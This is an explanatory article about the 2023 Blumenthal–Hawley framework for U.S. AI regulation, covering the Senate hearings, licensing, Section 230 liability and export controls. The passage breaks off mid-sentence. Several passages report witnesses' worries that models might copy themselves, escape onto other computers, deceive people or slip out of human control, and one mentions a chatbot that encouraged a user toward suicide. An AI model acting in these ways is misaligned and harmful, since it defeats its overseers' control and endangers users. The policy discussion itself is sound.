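# The Blumenthal–Hawley Bipartisan Framework for a U.S. AI Act (2023)

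## The Senate hearings that led to the framework

The Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act is a short blueprint for a federal law on artificial intelligence. Two U.S. senators, Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, and Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, published it in September 2023, less than a year after the chatbot ChatGPT came out. The text, which Senator Blumenthal's office posted online, runs to about 500 words and has five parts:

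- Companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models (AI models usable for many tasks, such as GPT-4) or models for high-risk uses (such as facial recognition) would have to register with a new independent oversight body and meet its conditions for a license.
- The oversight body could act against AI companies whose products cause harm, and injured people could sue on their own account, without the shield of Section 230, the 1996 provision that protects online services from most liability for content that others supply.
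- The government would use export controls, sanctions and other restrictions to keep advanced AI models and hardware from China, Russia, other adversary nations and countries that grossly violate human rights.
- Developers would have to disclose essential facts about their models' training data, limitations, accuracy and safety, and people would have a right to know when they are dealing with an AI.
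- Companies that use AI for consequential decisions would have to tell the people affected and offer them a human review, consumers would control the use of their personal data, and generative AI (AI that produces text, images or sound) would face strict limits where children are involved.

### Framework and bill

Unlike a bill, the framework had no number and no statutory wording to set out exactly what would change in the law, and Congress could not vote on it. Most of its sentences use the word "should". For example, it proposes a licensing system but does not define a "sophisticated" model or specify the oversight body's name, budget or place in government.

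Three months earlier, the same two senators had introduced an actual bill, the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act. According to *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers* (2023), from Senator Hawley's office, it would have added one clause to an existing statute to remove immunity in cases involving generative AI, and let people harmed by such models sue in federal or state court. The bill contained one of the framework's ideas in a form that Congress could have passed. *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, lists the framework as "proposed" but not enacted. This is accurate but a little misleading, since there was nothing yet to enact. The Georgetown research center CSET described the framework better, citing news reports that it would form the basis of a forthcoming bill.

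The framework came out of the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, an eleven-member panel with Blumenthal as chair and Hawley as the senior Republican. The subcommittee could call witnesses, question them under oath and build a public record, but a bill would still have needed approval from the full committee, the Senate, the House and the president. In the July volume of *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record of the hearings, Hawley said that in his short time in the Senate he had heard much talk about reining in large technology companies but had seen "absolutely zero movement" toward putting meaningful legislation on the Senate floor. He blamed the leaders of both parties.

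Axios' *Scoop* (2023) called Hawley a right-wing populist who had an "unusual alignment" with the liberal Blumenthal. Both had been state attorneys general, whose offices bring consumer cases against companies, and Blumenthal had held the post in Connecticut for 20 years. Blumenthal wanted "a cop on the AI beat", while Hawley wanted citizens to be able to go to court because he argued that rights mean nothing if nobody can enforce them.

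Blumenthal and Hawley also both saw social media as a warning. Blumenthal said that Congress had failed to act when it needed to, and that children had been exposed to predators and toxic content as a result. Hawley pointed out that many of the same companies, including Google, Microsoft and Meta, were now building or financing AI. The senators' fears differed somewhat, but an enforceable law would have addressed both. Blumenthal's "biggest nightmare" was the loss of millions of jobs, while Hawley's was a world in which two or three corporations control the technology.

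### The hearing of May 16, 2023

The subcommittee's first AI hearing began with a recorded opening statement in a cloned version of Blumenthal's voice. ChatGPT wrote the statement, and software trained on his floor speeches generated the audio. Three witnesses then testified: Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a well-known critic of the AI methods of the day.

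Altman asked for regulation in his opening remarks and suggested licensing and testing requirements for models "above a threshold of capabilities". Senator Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, then pointed out that nobody may build a nuclear reactor without a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. He asked whether an agency should license AI tools in the same way and be able to revoke the licenses, and Altman said yes to both.

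Altman gave his fullest answer when Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness for two or three concrete rules. The May volume of the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024) records that Altman proposed a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the license. He also wanted safety standards that would require a model to pass tests for dangerous abilities before release, such as whether it can copy itself and escape onto other computers. Finally, he called for audits by experts independent of both the company and the agency.

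The licensing Altman supported was narrower than what the senators later proposed. Senator Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, objected that the government could require companies to label AI-generated images without a licensing scheme. Altman agreed and said licensing was meant for models approaching artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people across the board), not for what models could already do. When Senator Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked where to draw the line, Altman said the easiest measure was the amount of computing power used in training, but he would prefer a list of capabilities, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. Under his approach, smaller companies, researchers and open-source projects (which publish their models for anyone to use) would face lighter rules. The framework includes none of these thresholds,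 and its example of a model that requires registration is GPT-4, which OpenAI was already selling. Altman later opposed licensing altogether.

Marcus also wanted an agency, modeled on the Food and Drug Administration. He said a company that plans to offer a system to 100 million people should first have to show outside scientists that the benefits outweigh the harms. After release, a "nimble monitoring agency" should track the system's effects and be able to recall it. He also asked for public funding for research on safer kinds of AI. He warned that if only the largest companies could meet the rules, the rules would keep out small competitors and change little else. Supporters of licensing have had to answer that concern ever since.

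Montgomery disagreed with both men about what to regulate. IBM's position, which she called "precision regulation", was to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. Congress would define the high-risk uses, apply the strictest rules to them, require companies to test AI in those uses for bias and other effects, and make sure people know when they are talking to a machine. Part of her argument was that regulators already had authority in their own fields, and that waiting for a new agency would delay action on harms that were already happening.

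Two senators pointed out weaknesses in this approach. Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, said that the existing agencies lacked money and many of the legal powers they would need, and Montgomery agreed. Hirono raised a more basic objection, asking how a rule about uses would distinguish between writing a joke and helping with election fraud when the same model can do both. Montgomery softened her position later in the morning. She told Graham that some tools might "potentially" need a license, and told Senator Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, that she could imagine the need for a specialized agency.

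The framework took something from each side. Its licensing requirement covers general-purpose models whatever their use, which is close to what Altman and Marcus proposed. It also covers models for high-risk uses, which was Montgomery's category, though she had not generally asked for licenses there.

Hawley and Blumenthal both had reservations about regulatory agencies. Hawley said that agencies usually end up under the control of the industries they regulate, and asked, "Why don't we just let people sue you?" Congress could create a federal private right of action, which would let injured people go to court without waiting for a regulator, and allow class actions. Altman asked whether people could already sue, but welcomed clearer laws. Marcus thought lawsuits were too slow, since a case can take a decade, and doubted that existing law covered harms such as mass-produced misinformation.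 Hawley answered that the threat of a suit is itself powerful. Blumenthal said that one could create ten new agencies, but that the companies "will run circles around them" if the agencies lack money and scientific expertise.

The framework reflects this exchange. It calls for both an agency and a right to sue, so that one remains if the other fails, and for strict conflict-of-interest rules for the agency's staff.

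### Hawley's five principles of June 2023

On June 7, three weeks after the hearing, Senator Hawley's office published *Hawley Announces Guiding Principles for Future AI Legislation* (2023). It describes five principles in a sentence or two each, and all five have a counterpart in the September text.

| Hawley, June 2023 | Framework, September 2023 |
|---|---|
| People may sue companies for harm that AI models cause | Kept, with enforcement by the oversight body added |
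| No harvesting of sensitive personal data without consent, with stiff penalties | Weaker: consumers should have "control" over the use of their data; no consent rule, no penalties named |
| Companies may not deploy or promote generative AI to children | Weaker: "strict limits" on generative AI involving children |
| No imports of AI chips and technology from China, and no help from American companies for China's AI | Import ban dropped; limits on transfers abroad kept and extended to Russia and other countries |
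| A license for anyone working on generative AI models | Kept, but for sophisticated general-purpose models and high-risk uses |

The licensing row is the surprising one because Hawley had said in May that an agency might work but that he preferred lawsuits, yet by June he wanted licenses, without specifying in his list who would issue them. The September text added an oversight body to issue them and made testing, audits and incident reports conditions of a license. It no longer covered every company with a generative model, since a small one might not count as "sophisticated," but it added companies working on facial recognition, which is not generative.

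The framework's language on children and personal data was vaguer than that of Hawley's June list. The list would have barred companies from offering generative AI to minors, while the framework called for "strict limits", which could mean anything from a ban to a parental setting. The framework also added a section on transparency and a right to human review. The June list had mentioned transparency only as one purpose of licensing and had not included a right to human review.

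### The hearing of July 25, 2023

By the second hearing, the White House had secured voluntary safety commitments from seven AI companies. Blumenthal welcomed them but called them "unspecific and unenforceable". He said he now wanted to move from general principles to writing "real laws". He listed the standards where he saw agreement forming: licenses for companies engaged in high-risk AI development, testing and audits by outside parties or a new agency, legal limits on the use of AI in elections and nuclear warfare, labels and watermarks on AI output, and data access for researchers.

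That list already contains much of the framework, and Blumenthal read it out before any witness spoke that day. The witnesses' written testimony, which he had read, may have influenced him, but the hearing looks more like a test of an existing plan than the source of it.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, spoke mainly about biological weapons. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether AI could help people make them. It found that models at the time could supply, "incompletely and unreliably", some of the steps that are hard to learn from textbooks or Google. Extrapolating from that, Amodei saw a substantial risk that models would fill in all the missing steps within two to three years. He asked Congress to secure the supply chain of chips and models against hostile actors, to require safety tests before new and more powerful models are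 released, including tests by third parties and government security experts, and to fund the science of measuring what models can do. He warned that an approval system would be "a rubber stamp" without better measurement. He cared less about whether a new or existing agency ran the tests than about having them in place by 2025 or 2026.

Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist whose work underlies much of modern AI, asked for licenses with standard duties to evaluate and reduce harm, independent audits, and restrictions on systems that pose unacceptable risks. He also wanted far more spending on safety research, and separate work on defenses against AI systems that escape human control, done in secure laboratories under international oversight. He said good regulation might make such a system 100 times less likely to appear. He called this his own calculation but did not explain it, so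 it is best read as an expression of how much he thought regulation could help.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, supported licensing and a national agency. He also said that people should have an absolute right to know whether they are dealing with a machine, that no algorithm should be able to decide to kill a human being, and that systems that break into other computers or copy themselves should trigger a kill switch. He wanted the government to force systems that break the rules off the market until the developer could show that the violation would not happen again. A company that did not understand its own product could go out of business under that rule. Russell saw this as an advantage because it would push private money into safety research on a scale that no government could match.

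Much of this reappears in the September framework. Bengio had asked for licensing and audits, Amodei and Altman for testing before release, and Russell and Montgomery for a right to know when one is dealing with an AI. The export controls partly address Amodei's concern about the supply chain. Blumenthal observed that aviation has a system for reporting accidents and incidents, while an AI company that discovered an alarming failure had no duty to tell anyone. All three witnesses favored such a duty, and the framework includes one, along with a public database.

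The framework has no forced recall, no ban on machines that decide to kill, and no money for safety research, even though Blumenthal had said in July that the new agency should invest in countermeasures as well as write rules. It does not mention open-source models, although all three witnesses had warned about the uncontrolled release of powerful ones. It also has no kill switch. In July Blumenthal had used "safety brakes", a term he credited to Microsoft, to mean the ability to shut down a dangerous system, but the only safety brakes the framework describes are human review and notice to people about whom an AI makes decisions.

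### The release and the hearing of September 12

AGORA dates the framework September 7, 2023. The senators announced it the next day, and *Bipartisan Senate Duo Offer Framework For Regulating AI* (Grande, 2023) reported it that day as a "long-awaited blueprint for crafting legislation". Blumenthal called it the first tough and comprehensive blueprint. Hawley was more cautious in a statement quoted in *A bi-partisan US AI Act* (Al-Masud). He said the principles should form the "backbone" of AI regulation and that the only open question was whether Congress was willing to act.

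The senators took the framework to the subcommittee on September 12, at a hearing called "Legislating on Artificial Intelligence". Crowell's *Oversight of AI* (2023) noted that the hearing came one day before the Senate's first AI forum, part of a separate effort by the chamber's leadership. Senator Blumenthal's office had named three witnesses: Microsoft president Brad Smith, NVIDIA chief scientist William Dally, and Boston University law professor Woodrow Hartzog. According to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023), Blumenthal told the news site CT Insider that he hoped to have a "detailed legislative proposal" ready for Congress by the end of the year.

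## Licensing of AI developers by an independent oversight body

In the copy that Senator Blumenthal's office posted, the framework's licensing paragraph has five sentences and about 120 words. In order, they cover which companies must register, the conditions for a license, the oversight body's powers, its job of reporting on AI's economic effects, and the conflict-of-interest rules required for its staff. The paragraph leaves out most of what a licensing law has to settle, and readers in 2023 made quite different assumptions about the rest.

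### Which companies would need a license

The framework would require registration for "sophisticated" general-purpose models and for high-risk uses, but it sets no threshold for "sophisticated." At the hearing of September 12, 2023, Senator Ossoff asked Microsoft's Brad Smith whether the law should cover whichever models are the most powerful at a given moment or every model above a fixed level of capability. Smith called this a critical question but did not choose, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record. He said that a model like GPT-4 may do 10,000 things well but is expensive to create, so only a few exist and the government can regulate them fairly easily. A threshold based on size or cost would miss his other example, an academic's cheap open-source model that does only four things well but that someone might use to create the next pandemic virus.

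In *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023), the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that supported the framework, wanted the law to include specific thresholds. It also wanted the oversight body to adjust them as training methods become more efficient, because a model's capability matters more than the number of computations used to train it. The senators' later Risk Evaluation Act sets a threshold of 10^26 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) and covers models whose training exceeded it, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). Officials can check this count fairly easily, but as training methods improve, models below the threshold will gain capabilities that previously required more computation than it allows.

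Whether a model counts as high-risk depends on how people use it, but the duty to register falls on the company that developed it. If a developer sells an image-recognition model for sorting photographs and the customer then uses it to identify suspects, it is unclear whether the developer would have to register. Smith praised the senators for covering companies that deploy AI as well as those that develop it, but the licensing paragraph mentions only developers.

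### A GPT-4-class model, from registration to an incident

A company that plans to train a model about as capable as GPT-4 and sell access to it would have to register, because it is "developing" such a model. It would presumably register before training starts, although the framework sets no date.

Whether a company may begin training a model depends on whether registering and getting a license are the same act. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024), a law review article mostly by Stanford researchers, treats them as different. Registration is little more than a formality that lets the government know who is doing what, while a license requires officials to review an application and decide. The article interprets the framework as requiring companies to register when they develop a model and to get a license before they deploy it. Smith also said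 that the license should "mostly" be for deployment, though companies might have to notify an independent authority when a training run begins and ends.

Others thought developers would need the license earlier. WIRED's *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023) reported that the senators wanted to "restrict work on language models" like GPT-4 to licensed companies. The Fashion Law's *As Governments Focus on AI, U.S. Senators Introduce Bipartisan Framework* reported that Daniel Colson, who ran an AI policy institute, praised the framework's "licensing requirements for training and deployment". The framework's wording is vague enough to allow all of these readings.

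The timing of licensing matters because a model can do harm before its release. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) points out that thieves can steal a model before deployment, and that companies often use a model internally and test it on a small scale first. It also describes the leak of Meta's LLaMA language model. Meta announced the model in February 2023 and let researchers apply for access, and within a week users had posted its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on several websites. But officials who license training have no finished model to test, so they can judge only the company and its plans.

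The company next sets up the four programs on which its license depends. The framework names them without describing them, but their usual meanings are clear enough:

- Risk management means working out what could go wrong and who is responsible for preventing it.
- Pre-deployment testing means checking the model for dangerous or faulty behavior before release.
- Data governance means rules for collecting, using and protecting the data.
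- Adverse incident reporting means telling the authorities when something goes wrong.

The Center for AI Policy wanted the licensing body to look at tests for malware writing, bioweapon design, self-copying and deception, and at the company's protections against theft.

Taken literally, the conditions require the company to maintain a testing program but don't require the model to pass the tests. If the tests show that the model gives real help with making a pathogen, the company has still met all four conditions, and the oversight body has no stated ground for refusing the license, so a statute would need to add one. Altman had proposed in May that models pass specific safety tests, but Guha and colleagues explained why such tests are hard to write. Crash tests work because they imitate common crashes, whereas nobody knows the full range of uses of a general-purpose model when its developer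 finishes it.

The framework lets the oversight body audit "companies seeking licenses", but doesn't make clear whether it could audit them after they are licensed. The auditors would also need a standard to audit against. New York City had trouble with this when it required bias audits of AI hiring tools, even though its law covered only one use of AI and one kind of harm. The law was due to take effect in January 2023, but according to Guha and colleagues, the city twice delayed enforcement because so many people submitted comments and asked what the audit had to include.

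The framework sets no deadline for licensing decisions and provides no appeal. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the usual model for AI licensing, took a median of 2.8 years to review drug applications between 1986 and 1992. By 2018 the median for standard applications was 10.1 months, though researchers suspected the agency had sped up by accepting weaker evidence. A developer could also challenge a refusal in court. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concluded that due process requires the government to define clearly when developers acquire a legal interest in their models. The dispute would probably be worst if the company had already paid to train the model.

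A licensed company that offers its model through its own servers can still change or withdraw it. If the company publishes the weights, other people will have copies that no later order to the company could recall. The framework does not specify whether a company could get a license for an open release, or whether people who modify an open model would need their own licenses. Ossoff raised a similar question about commercial products when he asked whether Microsoft would need a license to put a GPT model into Office, or whether the model would need one before its developer could offer it to Microsoft. Smith said it was more the latter, and compared it to aviation, where the Federal Aviation Administration certifies a new Boeing plane before United Airlines can fly it.

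Developers often update their models, and an update can change a model's behavior and risks. The framework has no rule on updates. Guha and colleagues asked how large an update must be before the developer has to apply for a license again. For medical devices, the FDA has begun to approve plans for limited future changes when it approves the device.

Some months after release, the company learns that criminals used its model to write malware that shut down a hospital. Its incident program should produce a report, and the case might enter the public database that the framework's transparency section calls for. But the framework does not define "adverse incident" or set a deadline for reporting one. The licensing paragraph also contains no penalties and no power to suspend or revoke a license, a power Altman had accepted in May. The oversight body could still act against the company under the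 framework's liability section. The licensing paragraph also sets no penalty for a company that never applies for a license. The 2025 bill would fine a developer $1 million for each day it deploys a covered model without taking part in the government's evaluation program, Nextgov reported.

State attorneys general might also take up the hospital case. The framework only suggests "considering" giving them the same enforcement powers as the oversight body. State enforcement would provide a backup if the federal body were slow or too friendly to industry, but states might interpret the law differently. Some federal drafting has since moved toward limiting the states' role. DLA Piper's *US Federal*, a 2026 analysis of the draft Great American AI Act, found that the bill could override several state laws that impose duties on AI developers.

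### The oversight body and the existing agencies

Smith told the subcommittee that it would be a mistake to expect one agency or one licensing regime to handle everything. He did not want to move the approval of every new drug from the FDA to the new body, so the FDA and other agencies would have to learn to assess AI themselves. Blumenthal agreed that existing agencies had rules for cars, planes and toys. He wanted the new body to adapt some of those rules and add new ones, but the framework's licensing paragraph does not mention a power to make rules.

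Anna Lenhart, who formerly led an AI ethics initiative at IBM, welcomed the framework but doubted that one body could have all the knowledge needed to oversee AI in self-driving cars, health care and housing. "That's where I get a bit stuck on the licensing regime idea," she told WIRED. The Stanford HAI policy brief *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) warned that an AI "super-regulator" could end up with redundant or conflicting jurisdiction.

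Smith's division of labor partly addresses this, since the new body could oversee the most advanced general-purpose models and leave drugs to the FDA. But the framework's high-risk trigger makes that division harder, because other agencies already oversee many high-risk uses. Guha and colleagues report that the FDA had approved 950 AI medical devices by August 2024. Without an exemption, the maker of such a device might need two approvals.

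The body's duty to report on AI's economic effects, including effects on jobs, is much weaker than its other duties. On September 12, Blumenthal first called mass unemployment "an issue that we don't deal with directly here" but later said that the framework "very much focuses on treatment of workers", including training. The first description is closer to the text, which provides for studying job losses but contains nothing about training workers.

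### Smith's case for licenses and Dally's doubts

Smith called licensing "indispensable in certain high-risk scenarios" but not sufficient for every issue. He compared it to a driver's license, saying that a company should not be able to offer an advanced model until it has a license. Hawley pressed him about children who use Microsoft's Bing chatbot and asked why parents should trust the company. Smith answered that he was not asking for trust, and said, "That's why you have a licensing obligation." Hawley replied that there was no such obligation yet.

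Microsoft had an obvious interest in licensing, since it could afford almost any licensing process and many of its rivals could not. Smith himself warned that the process should not be so hard that only a few big companies could get a license.

Anderljung and colleagues argued more generally that a license can prevent harm, while ordinary enforcement punishes a company after it has broken the rules. Governments already require similar permission in air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. But Anderljung and colleagues thought licenses were justified only for the highest-risk AI activities, where evidence suggests possible large-scale harm and other approaches look inadequate. They warned that licensing the AI systems of the time, which included the senators' own example, GPT-4, could burden developers too heavily. Their paper therefore supports a narrower scheme than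 the senators proposed, and the 10^26 threshold of 2025 looks like a step toward it.

NVIDIA's William Dally wanted to regulate AI according to its use, so that a model that determines a medical procedure would get more oversight than one that controls a building's temperature. He accepted that AI services in high-risk sectors might need "enhanced licensing and certification requirements". He thought model development would be hard to regulate, because even very large models fit on a big USB drive and developers could train them in another country. NVIDIA also had a stake in how developers were regulated, because it sells them chips.

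Dally also dismissed the fear behind many calls for licensing, that of uncontrollable artificial general intelligence, as "science fiction, not reality". He said a program's output cannot hurt anyone unless people connect it to something harmful. In critical applications, he would keep a human between the output and whatever it controls. Blumenthal replied that science fiction has a way of coming true.

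Dally's safeguard works only if companies keep a human in the loop, and in the same answer he mentioned autonomous vehicles, which are useful largely because no person has to approve each decision. The safeguard also does little against deliberate misuse, since the human in the loop is the attacker in cases like Smith's example of a model that helps create a virus.

### The objection that licenses protect large companies

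Many opponents argued that the largest companies would benefit most from licensing. Reason's *Harsh AI Regulation From Congress Imperils Innovation* (2023) argued that large companies can afford to deal with a licensing bureaucracy and can influence its rules, while a start-up might sell itself to a bigger company to avoid the cost. The magazine found it ironic that senators who often criticized concentration in the technology industry would build a "moat" around its leaders. The R Street Institute's *Is AI Policy Compromise Possible?* called the framework the most extreme of the AI proposals in Congress.

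Guha and colleagues looked for evidence in other industries. One study put the median cost of bringing a new drug to market at $1.141 billion, but that figure estimates research and development spending, so it does not isolate the cost of the approval process. A more relevant study linked lobbying by physicians' groups to a higher chance that a state would require licenses for health care occupations, which suggests that established groups sometimes want licensing because it limits competition. However, studies of previously unregulated health care occupations found that licensing improved the quality of service.

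The framework's licensing section ends by requiring strong conflict-of-interest rules to limit capture (an agency coming to serve the industry it regulates) and the "revolving door" between the two. These rules would help with officials who hope for a job at a company they license, but they would not stop companies from lobbying Congress over the licensing standards or lower the cost of applying.

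Anderljung and colleagues suggested broader remedies, including a waiting period before former regulators can work for the companies, involving a wide range of interest groups in rulemaking, and subsidies for smaller developers. They also warned that a regulator without enough expertise is easier to capture. This is a problem for the framework because many of the people who understand the most advanced models work for the companies that build them, and strict conflict-of-interest rules could make them harder to hire. To reduce the burden on applicants, the Center for AI Policy proposed a "fast-track" exemption for models that clearly pose no catastrophic risk, such as those for fraud detection.

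Americans for Prosperity's *Why Congress shouldn't require licenses to build AI products* objected that licensing was "a backhanded attempt to license speech", and asked whether a conservative chatbot would get approval. None of the framework's four conditions concerns political views, but the framework does not list the grounds for refusing a license, so it does not rule out refusing one over political views. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* found that the First Amendment may give some protection to models' algorithms or outputs, but that this does not prevent regulation.

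### Open models and enforcement

In June 2023, three months before the framework, the researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued that governments could not enforce a licensing rule. Their essay, *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, focused on the falling cost of training. Between 2012 and 2019, training an image classifier to the same performance became 44 times cheaper. They estimated that Falcon, one of the best open language models at the time, would cost less than $1 million to train. Its developers used 384 chips for 60 days, which would cost about $800,000 at the lowest price the essay gives, $1.44 per chip-hour, but about $2.3 million at the highest.

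Kapoor and Narayanan concluded that malicious developers would ignore the law, and that stopping them would take ever more intrusive surveillance of data centers. They argued that even licensing only the most powerful models would gain at most "a few years of time." In TIME's *The Debate Is Heating Up Over Who Controls Access to AI*, Adam Thierer of R Street similarly called the necessary surveillance "Orwellian" and doubted that China would follow the same rules.

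Kapoor and Narayanan also argued that licensing would concentrate the industry. This could be true even if, as they claimed, nobody could enforce it, because honest start-ups and universities might obey the law while criminals ignored it. Society would then lose some of the benefits of open models and keep some of the danger. One benefit is that outsiders can examine the models. Guha and colleagues noted that openness has helped people find and fix security flaws in software, citing a 2023 essay by Jeremy Howard of fast.ai, a group that teaches AI programming.

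Anderljung and colleagues agreed that open release can be an important public good and helps academics hold developers to account. They wanted more caution only for the most advanced models. Security researchers often keep a software flaw secret until the company has had time to fix it, and they suggested that developers might similarly hold back potentially dangerous models until they know how to release them safely. On this view, a few years' delay could be valuable if people use the time to prepare defenses.

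The senators did not settle whether developers would need a license to train a model or only to sell or offer one, and that choice affects how much surveillance enforcement would need. To license training, the government has to know what is happening inside data centers. A license to sell or offer a model is easier to enforce because companies advertise their products. Dally thought that governments could effectively regulate deployment, and Smith preferred to require a license at that stage. However, a deployment license would not prevent theft before release, or stop foreign developers or criminals who share models privately.

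Guha and colleagues had a more basic doubt about whether licenses would address the right danger. They found that Wikipedia's pointers on making a pandemic virus were substantially similar to those a chatbot had given students in a 2023 experiment, so stricter control of laboratories and materials might do more good. That comparison covered only the chatbots of the time, and Amodei's July 2023 testimony on biological weapons had already suggested that AI could increase the danger. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter and Ezell also questioned simply copying drug approval, because the product is hard to define and AI's harms are deeply uncertain.

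Stanford HAI saw more promise in incident reporting and in outside audits supervised by the government. These would help officials learn about risks and check companies' claims without a drastic increase in government capacity. The framework already included incident reporting and a form of auditing, and Congress could have required both without making developers wait for a license.

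## Liability, transparency, consumer protection and export controls

Licensing is meant to keep harmful models off the market, and the framework relies on enforcement by the oversight body and lawsuits by injured people when harm still occurs. In the text that AGORA reproduces, a company could face either if its models breach privacy, violate civil rights or cause other "cognizable harms" (harms that a court will recognize). The framework calls on Congress to let victims sue both companies and "perpetrators" where existing law offers no remedy for a new kind of harm. It also calls on Congress to directly prohibit explicit deepfakes (realistic fakes) of real people without their consent, child sexual abuse material from generative AI, and election interference.

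The liability section doesn't specify what a victim would have to prove. Under a negligence rule, she would have to show that the company was careless, while under strict liability she would only have to show that the product harmed her. The section also doesn't divide responsibility between the company that builds a model and the company that uses it. If a bank screens loan applicants with another firm's model and the model discriminates, it's unclear whether an applicant should sue the bank or the firm that built the model.

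### How Section 230 applies to a chatbot's false statement

Suppose someone asks a chatbot about a local accountant, and it falsely answers that she went to prison for stealing from her clients. If a Facebook user had posted this claim, she could sue the user but not Facebook, because Section 230 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. It is unclear whether a chatbot's answer counts as information provided by someone else.

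The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) explains that a service loses Section 230 immunity for content it helped create or develop. Many courts ask whether the service "materially contributed" to what made the content illegal. In a housing discrimination case against Roommates.com, a federal appeals court held that the site was immune for an open text box where users described the roommate they wanted, but not for search and email tools it had designed to limit listings by sex, sexual orientation and the presence of children.

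The accountant would argue that the chatbot composed the sentence itself, because if nobody had ever accused her of theft, the accusation did not come from someone else's website. The company could reply that its chatbot, much like a search engine, responds only when prompted and works from text other people wrote. Courts have often protected search engines. One appeals court threw out a man's defamation suit over a Google result that wrongly suggested he was involved in a case of indecency with a child, because Google had made only small automated edits to other people's text. Two trial courts also protected autocomplete suggestions.

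The Congressional Research Service expected Section 230's protection to vary with the product and the claim. A chatbot that quotes a web page is close to a search engine, but one that invents a prison sentence is not, so the company's argument looks weak in the accountant's case. Supreme Court Justice Neil Gorsuch leaned the same way in an oral argument quoted by GZERO Media, saying that AI generates content that "goes beyond picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content". Former Representative Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230, also thinks that a company that contributed to the content gets no immunity, according to Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026). By contrast, *Generative AI Is the Next Challenge for Section 230* (2023), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, urged Congress to "expand" the law to cover AI-generated content, arguing that a wave of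 lawsuits would stifle innovation. The word "expand" suggests that ITIF did not want to rely on the existing law either.

AI companies have been slow to test the question. Fortune (2025) reported that the chatbot company Character.AI had tried several defenses in a lawsuit without claiming Section 230. Lower courts have ruled on related uses of AI. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, a federal court in California found that X kept its Section 230 protection when it used generative AI to moderate posts, but that Meta might lose its protection by using AI to enhance advertisements.

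Even if Section 230 did not block the claim, the accountant could lose. A radio host sued OpenAI in June 2023 over false statements by ChatGPT, and in May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for the company on ordinary defamation grounds. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the court found that no reasonable person would take ChatGPT's output as fact given its warnings, and that OpenAI's work to reduce errors showed it had not been negligent.

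Other plaintiffs have done better so far. Claims Journal (2026) reported that a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck proceed with his lawsuit against Google over its Bard chatbot, which allegedly spread false accusations of sexual assault about him. A Minnesota solar company, Wolf River Electric, is seeking more than $100 million from Google because an AI summary falsely stated that the state's attorney general had sued it. Customers then canceled contracts, according to Quinn Emanuel, so the company can point to a financial loss.

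### The No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act

Hawley and Blumenthal had tried to settle the question in June 2023 with their bill, S. 1993. Its text, the U.S. Senate's *To waive immunity under section 230 of the Communications Act of 1934* (2023), would remove an online service's Section 230 immunity from any civil claim or criminal charge if the underlying conduct "involves the use or provision of generative artificial intelligence" by that service. It defines generative AI as a system "capable of generating novel text, video, images, audio, and other media" from prompts or other data that a person provides. Services would keep only a separate protection for removing objectionable material in good faith.

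The bill would have helped the accountant, but the word "involves" covers far more than her case. On December 11, 2023, a coalition ranging from the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation to Americans for Prosperity sent Senate leaders a letter, published by the R Street Institute (2023). The coalition argued that the bill's definition would cover autocomplete and perhaps grammar checkers, so a social network that offered them might become liable for its users' posts.

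In one of the letter's examples, a musician writes libelous lyrics and has an AI tool sing them, and the toolmaker could be sued for the musician's words. The bill also removed immunity from services but not from users. Someone who got ChatGPT to write something libelous and reposted it might therefore keep whatever protection Section 230 gives, while OpenAI would have none.

The coalition also worried that under the bill, the many platforms that use AI to find harmful posts could lose the protection that gets most lawsuits over moderation dismissed, and that states could enforce speech laws that Section 230 currently blocks. The letter cited a 2023 Texas bill that would have made online services liable for letting residents see information on how to get abortion pills.

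The letter takes the broadest reading of the bill at nearly every step. A court might well decide that a spelling suggestion has nothing to do with the conduct behind a libel claim. But the service would have to pay to defend a lawsuit to find out, and much of Section 230's value is that it ends such cases early. (That value has since shrunk. According to Masnick and Beadon in *section 230*, a running collection of Techdirt posts, a federal appeals court ruled in August 2026 that the law is a defense against liability, not immunity from being sued.) The senators could have answered much of the objection by removing protection only where the AI contributed to what made the content illegal.

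The framework's wording is broader than the bill's. It asks Congress to clarify that Section 230 "does not apply to A.I.", with no limit to generative AI. Taken literally, that would include the algorithms that choose which posts people see, even though several appeals courts have held that Section 230 covers their use.

Hawley asked the Senate on December 13, 2023, to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which skips the usual steps but fails if a single senator objects (Washington Examiner, *Hawley’s attempt to revoke Section 230 protections for AI blocked by Cruz*, 2023). In remarks that Techdirt's *The Day Ted Cruz Stopped A Bad Internet Bill* quotes, Hawley said the bill contained no regulation and only let parents go to court on the same terms as anybody else. He described a chatbot that had encouraged a user to kill himself, and said almost 30% of young people had used generative AI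 to deal with anxiety or mental health issues.

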